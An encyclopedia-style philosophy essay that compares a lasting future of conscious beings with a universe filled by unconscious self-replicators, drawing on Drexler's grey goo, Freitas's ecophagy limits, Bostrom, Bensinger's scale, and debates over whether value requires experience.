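# Conscious Futures Compared with a Universe Taken Over by Unconscious Replicators

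## Grey goo, pure replicators and the futures being compared

This problem in ethics compares two ways the very long run might turn out. One is a lasting future of conscious beings whose lives are worth living, and the other is a universe in which self-copying systems that feel nothing hold nearly all the reachable matter and energy and use it to make more of themselves. People who raise the comparison want to know which outcome is better and why, and whether competition pushes the world towards the worse one. They therefore draw on evolutionary theory and the philosophy of mind as well as ethics.

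A system is *conscious* if there is something it is like to be that system. Someone with a toothache is conscious, while a pocket calculator presumably isn't. *Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016), an essay on re-engineering the brain to be happy all the time, distinguishes valence from arousal, which is how intense the experience is. Excitement and drowsy contentment both feel good, but only excitement is high in arousal.

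*Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has for its own sake. Money is useful for what it buys, whereas a happy afternoon seems to be worth something even if nothing comes of it. A thing has *moral status* if its interests count morally for their own sake. The paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that machines with experiences, desires and the ability to reason could have moral status. The four ideas are distinct, at least in theory. A machine might be very clever and feel nothing, and a painting might have intrinsic value without having any interests. Philosophers disagree about whether anything unconscious has intrinsic value, and much of the ranking of these futures depends on the answer.

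### Replication and doubling

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a gene, a computer virus or a self-copying machine. Replicators are unusual because their copies also make copies. If each replicator takes a time *T* to build another, and every copy starts building immediately, then one replicator becomes 2^(*t*/*T*) replicators after a time *t*. This is exponential growth, in which the population multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time.

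The engineer Eric Drexler gave the standard example of exponential self-replication in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. He imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that can place a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), which is about as fast as a bacterium divides in good conditions. Working alone, the machine would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also copies itself, the population would double 36 times in those ten hours, reaching 2^36, or about 69 billion.

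Those 69 billion machines, if made mostly of carbon, would together weigh about a milligram, too little for anyone to notice. At the same pace, the population would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day if it could find enough material. It couldn't, because exponential growth stops when something runs out. The formula alone doesn't predict when that will happen, but it does imply that the last doubling uses as much material as all the earlier ones combined. A population can therefore look negligible until shortly before it has consumed half of the available material.

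### Drexler's grey goo

Drexler worried that such machines might get loose. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People who followed nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of materials atom by atom, came to call this the grey goo problem, in which a mass of self-replicating machines turns the available matter into copies of itself.

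Grey goo need not be grey or gooey, but Drexler liked the name because it makes a point about value. He suggested that machines capable of wiping out all life could be less inspiring than one kind of crabgrass. Such machines could be "superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable". Superiority in this sense is fitness, which is how well a type succeeds in leaving copies of itself in a given environment, and it can be measured by counting. Even if goo would always outnumber crabgrass, that wouldn't show which of them is better to have. Someone who thinks that winning shows merit needs a further premise to explain why success at copying is admirable whatever is being copied.

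*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine *Wired*, brought the idea to a wide public. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, grouped robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines together because all three could self-replicate, which he called a "dangerous amplifying factor". He meant that one machine can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Joy had spent twenty-five years working on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down a machine or a service, and he feared the same process using physical matter as its raw material.

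### What became of the forecast

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, quantified the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for the devouring of an environment. He estimated that the simplest workable goo machine would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. He also estimated that the Earth's living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, 23 per cent of it carbon. Starting from one such machine, the goo would need about 109 doublings to equal the mass of all that carbon, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

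But the arithmetic ignores nearly everything that would slow the machines down. Drifting from a single release point at average wind speed, they would take about 23 days to reach the far side of the globe, although releasing them at many points at once would avoid this delay. They could also run short of some ingredients. Sulphur is the worst case for the designs Freitas considered, and waiting for enough of it could make each generation up to 41 times longer. Living matter may not hold enough energy for its own complete conversion either, because a diamond-like machine stores more chemical energy than the wood or flesh it is made from. Ordinary rock holds even less fuel, which is why the goo in this analysis threatens the biosphere but leaves the planet beneath it largely intact.

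Freitas thought heat was the more restrictive limit. Billions of tonnes of machines working at once would warm the Earth's surface. If converting each kilogram required about 100 megajoules, goo that worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C would take around 20 months to finish. Faster goo would run hotter and be detected sooner. The 20 months is therefore roughly how long the goo would take if it stayed near the threshold at which climate measurements could detect it, not a physical minimum. It is reassuring only if somebody is watching and has defences ready. Freitas recognised this, and ranked "our determination and readiness to stop them" as the most important limit of all. He also thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a device that can digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate work.

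Drexler himself then played down the scenario. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper in *Nanotechnology* arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines. The announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still acknowledged that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators. In his Times Higher Education article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but said that advanced nanotechnology raises other serious concerns.

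This work makes accidental grey goo look improbable and leaves grey goo poorly supported as a forecast. It gives much less reason to doubt that someone could build it deliberately, and all its figures are for machines that nobody has made.

The value of a universe of grey goo doesn't depend on how likely that outcome is. We can judge that a plague that killed everybody would be worse than one that killed half without expecting either. Likelihood does matter a great deal when deciding how much effort to spend on prevention. But the limits Freitas found apply only to goo, which is one sort of replicator, and only to how fast it could spread on one planet. A takeover of the reachable universe, meaning the part that expansion from Earth could ever get to, might take millions of years and still have the same result.

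### Pure replicators

Gómez-Emilsson's broader notion is the *pure replicator*, which he defines as an intelligence indifferent to the valence of its own conscious states and everyone else's. It "invests all of its energy and resources into surviving and reproducing", and would keep doing so even if this caused continuous suffering, including its own. Its advantage over other minds is that it puts no energy or resources into making the world better.

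For Gómez-Emilsson, a pure replicator is indifferent to how it feels, whereas most animals care a great deal. He rejects the objection that people must already be pure replicators because natural selection has only ever produced replicators, since that reading would make the term useless. On his account, evolution took up pleasure and pain because they motivate, so animals came to want comfort and company even though genes have no desires. People also watch films, make love and do philosophy, none of which is the most efficient way of leaving copies. He sees these habits as survivals from an evolutionary past, which persist because the present economy has plenty to spare.

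Few of his examples of what might replace them resemble grey goo. One is a colleague on stimulants who cares only about income. Another, from the economist Robin Hanson, is an economy of minds running as software, where the most productive minds are copied most and do nearly all the work, which is boring nearly all the time. Their experience might be close to neutral, faintly pleasant, or outright bad. Smiling would disappear if it took attention without adding output. He suspects that exotic nanotechnology would be easier to stop than people who hollow themselves out to compete.

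The workers in that economy are conscious. A system counts as a pure replicator because of what it cares about, whether or not it feels anything. It might suffer, feel very little, or enjoy itself, and the essay has a heading about becoming a pure replicator "even if you love it". An *unconscious replicator takeover* is the special case in which the replicators have no experience at all and control nearly all reachable resources.

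Even that takes a slightly generous reading, because grey goo is hardly an intelligence, and a thing with no conscious states can't strictly be indifferent to their valence. But the behaviour is the same, since everything goes into survival and copying and nothing into anyone's welfare. The distinction between conscious and unconscious replicators still matters because the two cases call for different arguments. We can object to the outcome for the replicators' sake if they suffer, but if they feel nothing, whatever is wrong with it must lie elsewhere, for instance in what they displaced.

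### A society with nobody in it

Grey goo is one design repeated until the matter runs out, and its simplicity alone makes it easy to dismiss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future that is harder to dismiss, which he called a Disneyland with no children. It is a technologically advanced society full of structures more intricate and more intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nothing is conscious. He thinks competition might produce such a society if consciousness turned out to use resources and rivals could do without it.

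*Losing the Future*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines, later expresses a similar idea. It notes that the computer Deep Blue played chess well without consciousness and suggests, explicitly as a best guess, that a superintelligence could reshape the universe without it too.

Grey goo and Bostrom's society both lack experience, but the society is complex and the goo is not. Comparing them can therefore help someone work out why they find grey goo worthless. If the reason is that nobody is there to feel anything, then Bostrom's society is worthless too, despite its science and engineering. If the reason is that goo is monotonous and stupid, that objection may not apply to the society, and one would have to accept that a universe without feeling could be rather good. Many people probably hold both reasons and have never needed to separate them.

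Bostrom's description can mislead because it combines two conditions. He stipulates that the society contains no conscious beings and no beings whose welfare has moral significance. Someone who believes that an unconscious system could have moral status would accept that nobody's welfare matters in the society he defines, but would deny that this is true of every society without consciousness.

### Five outcomes, and one published scale

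The comparison in its simplest form has two sides, but arguments about it tend to slide between at least five outcomes.

1. **A lasting good future.** Conscious beings with lives worth living carry on for something like as long as physics permits.
2. **A good future that ends early.** The same beings flourish for a thousand years, or a million, and then die out or lose to something else.
3. **A conscious and miserable future.** There is plenty of experience, it goes on for a very long time, and most of it is bad.
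4. **Unconscious replicators.** Systems that feel nothing hold nearly everything, as simple goo or as an intricate society.
5. **A lifeless universe left untouched.** Nobody feels anything, and the stars burn down with nobody making use of them.

Replacing one of these futures with another changes the question. A universe of unconscious replicators may seem dreadful compared with a lasting good future but preferable to endless misery. It is also easy to confuse with an untouched universe, which is equally devoid of feeling but contains no machinery and has displaced nobody. A good future may also end early because replicators take over, so one history can contain both. The good years then count only if we judge the whole history rather than just its final state.

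Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, devised a seven-band scale that covers many of these futures. *Strong Utopia* means that the future achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value. *Weak Utopia* falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious versions of human civilisation. *Pretty Good* is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in about 2022. *Conscious Meh* and *Unconscious Meh* are both worse than Pretty Good but at least as good as an empty universe. Conscious Meh contains a lot of experience, while Unconscious Meh contains little or none, as in Bensinger's example of a universe tiled with tiny molecular squiggles. *Weak Dystopia* is worse than an empty universe, and *Strong Dystopia* is about as bad as physics allows.

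A lifeless universe is a sensible zero for this scale because "bad" then means worse than no life at all, not just disappointing. A lasting good future belongs in the top three bands and a miserable one in the bottom two. Gómez-Emilsson's bored software workers could fall on either side of zero, depending on whether their days are faintly pleasant or unpleasant. Squiggles and goo belong in Unconscious Meh if they are no worse than a lifeless universe.

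Bensinger's definitions don't rank Conscious Meh above Unconscious Meh, despite the order in which they are listed. Both bands cover the same range of value, from emptiness up to the edge of Pretty Good, and they differ in how much experience there is. A particular unconscious future could therefore be better than a particular conscious one if unconscious things can have value, a question the definitions leave to the rater. The scale also has no band for a good future that ends early. A thousand splendid years followed by nothing would realise a tiny fraction of the value the universe could have held, so the scale would probably place them in one of the Meh bands, along with an endless future of lives barely worth living.

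## The argument that value requires experience

The usual reason for preferring a lasting good future to a universe of unconscious replicators is that nobody in the replicators' universe would enjoy or mind anything. The argument has the following steps.

1. Nothing is good or bad unless it enters into some conscious life or affects one.
2. Unconscious replicators have no experiences, and nobody else in the universe they fill has any either.
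3. So nothing in their universe is good or bad, and it has no intrinsic value.
4. A lasting future of conscious beings whose lives are worth living has positive value.
5. So the conscious future is better.

Premise 2 is mostly a matter of definition. A takeover only has to cover nearly all resources, so a few conscious beings might survive, but the argument still applies to the part of the universe the replicators hold. Premise 4 is close to true by description, though it assumes that if lives are good for the people living them, the universe is better for containing them. Some philosophers also suspect that conscious lives are bad on balance. But most of the dispute is about premise 1, which we can call the experience premise.

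The premise that value requires experience is stronger than it needs to be to rank the conscious future above the unconscious one. Someone who thought an unconscious civilisation's science had a little value of its own could still prefer the conscious future. The premise also implies that any future in which good experience outweighs bad is better than any unconscious future, whatever their sizes or achievements. One mouse, content for an afternoon in an otherwise dead universe, would be better than a galaxy full of unconscious engineers. Some people accept this. Anyone who can't has a reason to doubt the premise, unless they are imagining that the engineers enjoy their work.

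### Sidgwick's case

The classic defence comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*. Eating and resting keep an animal alive, but Sidgwick could find nothing good or bad in them when he considered them purely as movements of particles, and he couldn't conceive of prolonging those movements as a rational aim. He concluded that if human life has ultimate value, the value must lie in its conscious side.

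Sidgwick then attacked a view that he thought some influential writers had taken from zoology, on which an organism's wellbeing is its tendency to preserve itself or its kind. He complained that "wellbeing" would then add nothing to being except the promise of more being. Wellbeing in this sense is roughly what a replicator is good at. Sidgwick replied that if all life were as undesirable as its worst stretches, he would judge anything that prolonged it to be simply bad. The mere existence of human organisms, "even if prolonged to eternity", didn't seem to him desirable at all.

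The reply works against anyone who thinks survival is good whatever it feels like. It has less force against the view that survival is good for replicators that feel nothing, because painful survival could be bad even if unfeeling survival were mildly good. For the unfeeling case, Sidgwick offers only his remark about particles, in which he reports what he can't conceive.

Sidgwick has more to say about the other things people value, such as beauty, knowledge and freedom. He first asks the reader to consider calmly whether any of these would be worth having apart from all consciousness, and he thinks it clear that they wouldn't. He says nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate, although G. E. Moore said in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* that he did.

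Sidgwick next turns to ordinary judgements, noting that people seem to praise these ideals roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. Science gains honour when it produces useful results, and when a line of research is seriously questioned, as vivisection was in his day, both sides generally argue about its usefulness. He admits that this evidence can't be conclusive, since many cultivated people treat knowledge and art as ends in themselves. Another difficulty is that praise for knowledge could follow happiness in much the same way if knowledge were valuable in itself and also tended to make people happy.

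Sidgwick's last step is to ask what, if not happiness, settles how much truth is worth how much beauty, or how much pain we should accept for either. He had never found a systematic answer that he thought deserved serious consideration, so he settled on hedonism, the view that pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself. This seems the weakest part of the case. Several things could be valuable without a common measure, and people choose between career and family without one. But the comparison with replicators depends only on a claim broader than hedonism, that whatever is ultimately good lies within conscious life.

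### Knowledge and achievement within conscious lives

Sidgwick saw that one of the two claims could be true without the other. He describes a man who would rather know a painful truth than half-believe a comfortable fiction. If the man later learned that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, even though the discovery wouldn't change what he had experienced. So he wanted a relation between his mind and the world that the experience alone didn't supply. Sidgwick allows that someone could stretch "conscious life" to include such relations. Knowledge and freedom would then count alongside happiness, and others would add love and achievement.

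This wider view still ranks the conscious future first. Replicators might store an accurate map of every star, but nobody would know where the stars are. Hedonists don't have to explain why a system without experiences has no pleasure, because pleasure is an experience. Defenders of the wider view do have to explain why knowledge, if it has value beyond how it feels, would be worth nothing in a system that has the information but not the feeling.

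Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, separates what makes someone better off from what makes a thing capable of being better or worse off. Pleasure, knowledge and satisfied desires are candidates for the first, and he argues that consciousness is the second. He compares this to weight, which depends on mass, although only things bound by a gravitational force have weight. Similarly, on a very permissive theory, a thermostat might desire a temperature of 20 degrees, get it, and be no better off. Lee doesn't believe this account of desire and welfare himself, but he uses it to show that goods can be non-experiential even if only conscious beings benefit from them.

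One of Lee's reasons for giving consciousness this role is that certain questions seem misplaced, such as whether a pot plant's life is worth living or whether McDonald's is better off than you are. Another is that consciousness and welfare both concern how things are *for* somebody, so it would be odd if a thing could fare well or badly when there was no way things were for it. Lee calls this second reason speculative, but it probably draws many people to the experience premise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues against making consciousness a condition of welfare, and a reader who agrees will think Lee's questions are merely unfamiliar.

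Even if Lee is right, his theory doesn't establish the experience premise, because it covers only welfare, which is value for somebody, while the premise covers every kind of value. A canyon might make the universe better without anything being good for the canyon. To rule this out, we have to assume that nothing is good unless it is good for someone. Sidgwick's claim doesn't need this assumption because it is about ultimate good in general, but it rests on the judgement about unseen beauty that Moore rejected.

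### Valence and the seven assumptions

In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) holds that experiences have intrinsic value, positive or negative, according to their valence, and he calls pure replicators valueless. He writes *v*(*s*|*i*) for the valence of a system *s* when it receives an input *i*, and assumes that there is a fact about what it is. An altruistic intelligence considers both valence and efficiency when it chooses which systems to use, while a pure replicator considers only efficiency. On this account, a system that feels nothing has no valence, so its efficiency adds nothing to the value of the universe.

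The result is close to Sidgwick's hedonism but more ambitious. Sidgwick thought that only the person having a feeling could directly judge how desirable it was, while Gómez-Emilsson hopes to calculate valence from a mathematical description of the experience. His version also makes copying harmless in itself. He imagines a very lucky universe, wonderful by his standard, in which pleasant experience is the most efficient way to process information, so even selfish replicators produce enormous amounts of bliss.

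He lists seven background assumptions and says they support one another and must appear together, but the ranking of the two futures doesn't depend on most of them.

| Assumption | What it claims | Does the ranking need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness realism | Experience is a real and definite feature of the world | Yes, in some form |
| Qualia formalism | Consciousness is quantifiable in principle | No, though it would help in weighing good experiences against bad |
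| Valence structuralism | How good an experience feels depends on its structure | No, so long as some experiences do feel good |
| The pleasure principle | Pleasure and pain motivate people even when they think otherwise | No |
| Physicalism | The equations of physics fully describe how the world behaves | No |
| Open individualism | We are all one consciousness, in some sense | No |
| Universal Darwinism | Natural selection works at every level of organisation | No, but it supports the fear that replicators will win |

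Consciousness realism matters because if experience is an illusion, the two futures differ only in complexity. Gómez-Emilsson holds a strong version of realism, since he thinks your present experience is as definite a fact as the mass of an electron. A weaker version would be enough, because someone who thinks consciousness has blurry boundaries can still say that a happy child is conscious and a speck of goo is not.

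Open individualism, the view that everyone is the same subject, is the strangest assumption and the one the argument needs least. A happy afternoon is good whether or not that view is true. Gómez-Emilsson says its truth is "less relevant" to his article than the fact that people can experience it as true, which might affect how society develops. The argument doesn't need physicalism either, since someone who believes in immaterial souls could rank the futures in the same order.

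The pleasure principle has a corollary that Gómez-Emilsson calls the tyranny of the intentional object. People credit outside things with the pleasure those things cause, so they say that ice cream is great when they could say that they feel good eating it. If he is right, we would tend to believe that forests and paintings are good in themselves even if only our enjoyment of them were good. That belief would then be weaker evidence against the experience premise. This doesn't establish the premise, because people may give objects too much credit in general and still be right about some of them.

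The ranking depends most on the claim that only experience has value, but none of the seven assumptions states it. Someone could accept all seven and still think an unvisited forest is worth something. Gómez-Emilsson nevertheless uses the claim when he calls replicators valueless. It appears the following year in *Consciousness vs Replicators*, the notice for a talk (Gómez Emilsson, 2018), as a condition of his ethical proposal, which holds "in as much as we believe" that value is found in the quality of experience.

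### Corporations, computer code and brain modules

Bostrom (2004) supports the premise in *The Future of Human Evolution* with examples of complicated things that hardly anyone values for their own sake. The examples come from a scenario in which minds run as software. To stay competitive, these minds hire specialist modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their deciding. The economy fills with odd assemblies of modules, some much simpler than a human mind and some much larger. Bostrom asks whether we would favour a world in which these assemblies had replaced us.

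His examples of larger assemblies are corporations and nation states. They contain people, but we generally assume that a company feels no pleasure or pain beyond what its members feel, and we close it down without remorse when it benefits no sentient creature. He notes that some extreme nationalists see the state differently. His examples of smaller assemblies are pieces of computer code, which we don't think it wrong to erase, and modules of the brain. Surgically removing a module, perhaps one that causes epilepsy, harms nobody if the rest of the brain works better afterwards. He thinks most of us would value alien assemblies about as complex as a human brain only if we thought they could have experiences.

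People can judge that deleting a spreadsheet formula is harmless without having any opinion about replicators, so these analogies don't simply assume what they are meant to support. A premise that explains many such judgements gains some credibility. But the cases differ from an advanced unconscious society in several ways. A typical piece of code is simple and has no aims. The epileptic module is making its owner ill, so removing it would be justified even if it had a little value of its own. And a company's fortunes are so closely tied to those of its staff and customers that it is hard to judge the company alone.

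A cleaner test would be to imagine destroying something unconscious, intricate and full of purposes, for no reason and with nobody affected, and ask whether anything of value had been lost. But that is almost the original question. Bostrom answers that most of us would value such a thing only if it were conscious, but he is reporting the opinion in dispute. The analogies make the premise that value requires experience more attractive to people who already lean towards it, but its opponents can accept the verdict in every case and explain it differently.

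Corporations may not be a safe example anyway. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, argues that firms and states can be well or badly off without being conscious. A firm has aims, such as profit, that its members need not share. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a firm that meets its aims is better off. Suppose a company raises wages and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and shareholder gains, yet it seems natural to call the change bad for the company. One could reply that this only means it is bad for the company's profits or survival, much as damp is bad for a piano.

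Takahashi's final position gives little support to the claim that unconscious replicators can have well-being. It replaces the rule that only things capable of consciousness can have well-being with a weaker one, on which a thing must either be capable of consciousness or have a part that has well-being. A firm can qualify because it has people in it, but grey goo can't because no part of it feels anything. The weaker rule is in some tension with the argument about aims, which didn't rely on the people inside the firm and would seem to apply equally to a replicator with plans.

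### What "worth nothing" means

In this argument, "worth nothing" means having zero value, neither good nor bad. Bensinger's scale assigns zero to a lifeless universe. If value requires experience, unconscious replicators also rate zero, as does every other arrangement of unfeeling matter. Sidgwick remarks in a footnote that we seem to have no ground for calling one part of the non-sentient universe better than another, considered in itself. If so, unconscious replicators that consume a dead galaxy make nothing worse, provided that no conscious being would ever have lived there or been affected.

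Reaching an outcome worth zero can still be a disaster. If replicators destroy a flourishing civilisation, its people may suffer horribly, and the future they would have had is lost. The takeover is bad because of this suffering and loss, and the replicators' later activities make it no worse.

Having a welfare level of zero also differs from having no welfare level. Lee compares welfare to electric charge. A photon can't have a positive or negative charge, but it has a charge value of zero. He imagines a conscious being called Zero that can experience only grey, neither pleasantly nor unpleasantly, and has no desires or knowledge. On Lee's theory, Zero still has a welfare level. Takahashi supports this with the case of Daisy, who loses all capacity for pleasure, pain and desire in an accident but remains conscious. We can say that Daisy is worse off than she used to be, which we can't say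 of a chair, and the comparison makes sense only if she has some welfare level now. The distinction also matters for moral status, because van der Deijl thinks sentient beings have moral status in virtue of the welfare level that sentience gives them.

Like a chair, an unconscious replicator has no welfare. If we value a universe by adding up the welfare of everyone in it, a universe containing only these replicators is worth zero. But its average welfare is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero, so a person who ranks universes by average welfare needs a further rule to place this one. The step from "nobody is there" to "worth zero" is natural, but it depends on how we calculate a universe's value from the welfare of the individuals in it.

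A universe containing a trillion copies of Zero would also add up to nothing. Consciousness alone therefore doesn't make the conscious future better, so premise 4 has to specify that the lives are good. On the related question of moral standing, *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that more people ground it in sentience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, than in consciousness alone, because it is easier to see what claims a being has on us if it can feel pleasure and pain. The paper's own view is that artificial persons need neither sentience nor consciousness to have moral standing.

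### Conscious machines

The argument doesn't mention human beings or living tissue. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. His unconscious society is worthless because its machines have no experiences, not because they replaced biological humans. If the machines were conscious and their lives were as good as ours, their future would be worth as much as a human one of the same size, and more if their lives were better. Someone may still regret the end of humanity, and any harm to the people replaced would count in full, but a preference for humans as such needs a separate argument.

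*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a narrower standard, under which experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones. One motive is to avoid mistaking satisfied goals for happiness. A machine that wants only paperclips gets what it wants in a universe full of them, but few people would call that universe splendid. It is even harder to care about an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". These are good examples, but they don't require the narrower standard. If the switch feels nothing, it already has no value under the premise that value requires experience, and that premise doesn't dismiss conscious minds that are unlike ours.

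A commenter on the post objected that a species without humour or friendship could use the same standard to dismiss human experiences, and would be mistaken. The post's author replied that such a species would merely have different values, and that nobody could show it was objectively wrong. The commenter then asked about aliens who had never felt anything like torture and so saw nothing bad in the torture of humans. This case is awkward for the narrower standard because most of us think that how torture feels to the victim is reason enough to call it bad, whether or not the onlooker has experienced anything like it.

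The argument that value requires experience doesn't settle which machines would be conscious. Gómez-Emilsson describes theories on which two systems could produce the same outputs by the same algorithms while only one had experiences. If such a theory is true, two machine civilisations could look the same from outside even though one was as good as the best human future and the other was worth nothing.

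## Arguments that unconscious replicators could have value

An unconscious civilisation is worth nothing only if value requires experience. Many people reject that premise for reasons unrelated to replicators. They think a canyon has value even if nobody visits it, or that a tree can do well or badly, or that knowledge is good wherever it exists. Whether they should value replicators depends on which of these views they hold, and often on whether the replicators are grey goo or the intricate society Bostrom describes.

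### Beauty with nobody to see it

In *Chapter III*, Moore answers Sidgwick by asking the reader to imagine two worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in harmonious combination. The other is a heap of filth with hardly a redeeming feature. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody can enjoy the first or be repelled by the second. Moore still thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist. He adds that if we could achieve no greater good, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. Anyone who agrees that the beautiful world is better, even in this extreme case, has given up Sidgwick's principle.

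If Moore is right, it matters what replicators look like. Goo that dismantled a galaxy would replace nebulae and ringed planets with something close to his heap. An untouched lifeless universe contains a lot of beautiful scenery, so ugly goo could fall below zero on Bensinger's scale and count as a *Weak Dystopia* even if nobody suffered. Suppose the last person alive could release goo that would start work only after her death, in a universe that would never contain another conscious being. On Moore's view she ought not to release it, but if value requires experience, her choice makes no difference. An elaborate unconscious society might be better than goo, since its structures could be as beautiful as a coral reef, though efficient copying doesn't guarantee beauty.

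Moore didn't hold this view for long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he said later in the same book that beauty alone has little value at most and may have none. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

Moore could concede this much and still treat beauty as important, because he thought the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have alone. He called this the principle of organic unities. Let *a* be the value of admiring contemplation on its own, *b* the value of existing beauty on its own, and *c* the extra value that arises when somebody admires beauty that really exists. The whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore thought that *a* was moderate and *c* significant, but that *b*, the only one of the three present in a universe without observers, was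 tiny or zero.

There is also a problem with the test, because comparing the two worlds requires picturing them, and a sunset is more pleasant to picture than a heap of filth. Moore stipulates that nobody sees either world, but imagining them is much like seeing them. Some of the preference for the beautiful world may come from the pleasure of imagining it, and it's hard to tell how much would remain without that.

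### Life without feeling

Sunlight is good for a maple and acid rain is bad for it, whether or not anyone cares about the maple. The philosopher Paul Taylor concluded in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own and deserves respect for its own sake. Philosophers call views like this biocentric. Taylor didn't extend his view to machines, whose purposes he thought came from the people who made them.

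John Basl and Ronald Sandler doubt that organisms can have a good of their own if machines cannot. They explain a plant's purposes by its history. Flowers make nectar because nectar brought pollinators to their ancestors, so its purpose is to attract pollinators, and whatever helps the plant's parts serve their purposes is good for the plant. But a wheelbarrow's handles also have a purpose, because somebody chose them for what they do. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, notes that Basl and Sandler accept the awkward result that artefacts also have a good of their own.

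Grey goo would easily qualify on this account. If its copies varied and the better copiers spread, natural selection would shape the goo much as it shaped the maple. This would strengthen the case for the goo with each generation and weaken Taylor's point about makers. But the account also oddly implies that a replicator formed by pure chance would have no purposes and no good, even if it matched an evolved one atom for atom.

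Bruckner proposes a stricter test, which automobile engines fail. He thinks a thing has a welfare if it maintains and renews itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings, and he calls such things autopoietic. Bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places, and a Venus flytrap closes only if something trips two triggers within 20 seconds, which keeps it from wasting energy on false alarms. He expects some near-future machines to pass. Simple goo might not, since a machine that copies itself quickly and then falls apart is making other things rather than maintaining itself. By his test, a society of self-repairing machines would be full of individuals with a welfare.

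Bruckner doesn't claim to prove this. He argues that self-maintenance explains why humans and deer have welfare, and that they take no interest in much of what matters to their welfare, such as their gut bacteria or a faster pulse when they run from danger. But humans and deer can also feel pleasure and pain, so either self-maintenance or feeling could explain these uncontroversial cases. Healthy gut bacteria might matter to a deer only because they affect how it feels, or how long it lives to feel anything.

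Dussault's *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* takes up Wayne Sumner's objection to any attempt to derive an organism's welfare from its biological functions. Roughly, the objection is that a healthy oak is a good specimen of an oak, but it takes a further argument to show that health is good for the oak. Basl himself came to think that biocentrists face a dilemma, according to a review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. If they reject the historical account of purposes, they cannot explain how a plant can have a welfare, and if they accept it, they must give moral status to many things that he thinks nobody will want to include. Either way, unconscious replicators would have no better claim to moral status than a simple artifact such as a wheelbarrow.

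The chemist Michael Mautner treats the spread of life as a goal in itself. His life-centred ethics values the self-propagating patterns of genes and proteins, and he has proposed seeding other solar systems with microbes. He would count a galaxy full of bacteria as a success. If bacteria feel nothing, that galaxy would be an unconscious replicator takeover, so his view is about as close as anyone comes to valuing such an outcome for itself. But Mautner's ethics gives no reason to value a self-replicating diamond machine that devoured the bacteria, since it would have no genes or proteins. This restriction is open to question. If self-propagation is what makes life valuable, the chemistry shouldn't matter, and valuing the chemistry itself starts to look like favoring our relatives.

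If a biocentrist adds up the value of individuals and counts every machine and every cell equally, replicators that consumed the biosphere would increase total value by a factor of several hundred. Freitas's 109 doublings would produce 2^109 machines, or about 6 × 10^32, while estimates of the number of living cells on Earth are usually around 10^30. Taylor avoids this conclusion because he thinks we have duties to organisms, such as not harming them, but no duty to produce as many as possible. His view therefore gives us no reason to prefer a universe with more replicators.

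### Desire without experience

A replicator might also have desires. On one popular theory, your life goes better when you get what you want. Wanting something doesn't seem to require constant awareness of it. You may have wanted a holiday for months while rarely thinking about it. If desires needn't be conscious, perhaps something that is never conscious could have them and benefit when they are satisfied.

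Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, finds this version of the argument too simple, because "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, you want something if you are motivated to bring it about. Corporations plausibly want things in this sense, yet Mogensen writes, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." The behavioural sense also fails to account for self-sacrifice. If you leave the last slice of pizza out of politeness, you have done what you were most motivated to do, but you have still given something up. Mogensen thinks that getting what you want benefits you only if you want it with some enthusiasm or liking. He calls this attitudinal desire and argues that it involves *affect*, the psychologists' term for emotions and related states.

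Grey goo barely has desires even in the behavioural sense. A machine that runs through a fixed sequence has no beliefs about where the carbon is, so saying it wants carbon is like saying water wants to run downhill. An intelligent replicator would have behavioural desires if it modelled its surroundings, made plans and revised them when they failed. It could not merely appear to have these desires, because having them consists in being organised that way. But it might only appear to have attitudinal desires, since a system could be very skilled at hunting for carbon without having anything in it that resembled liking.

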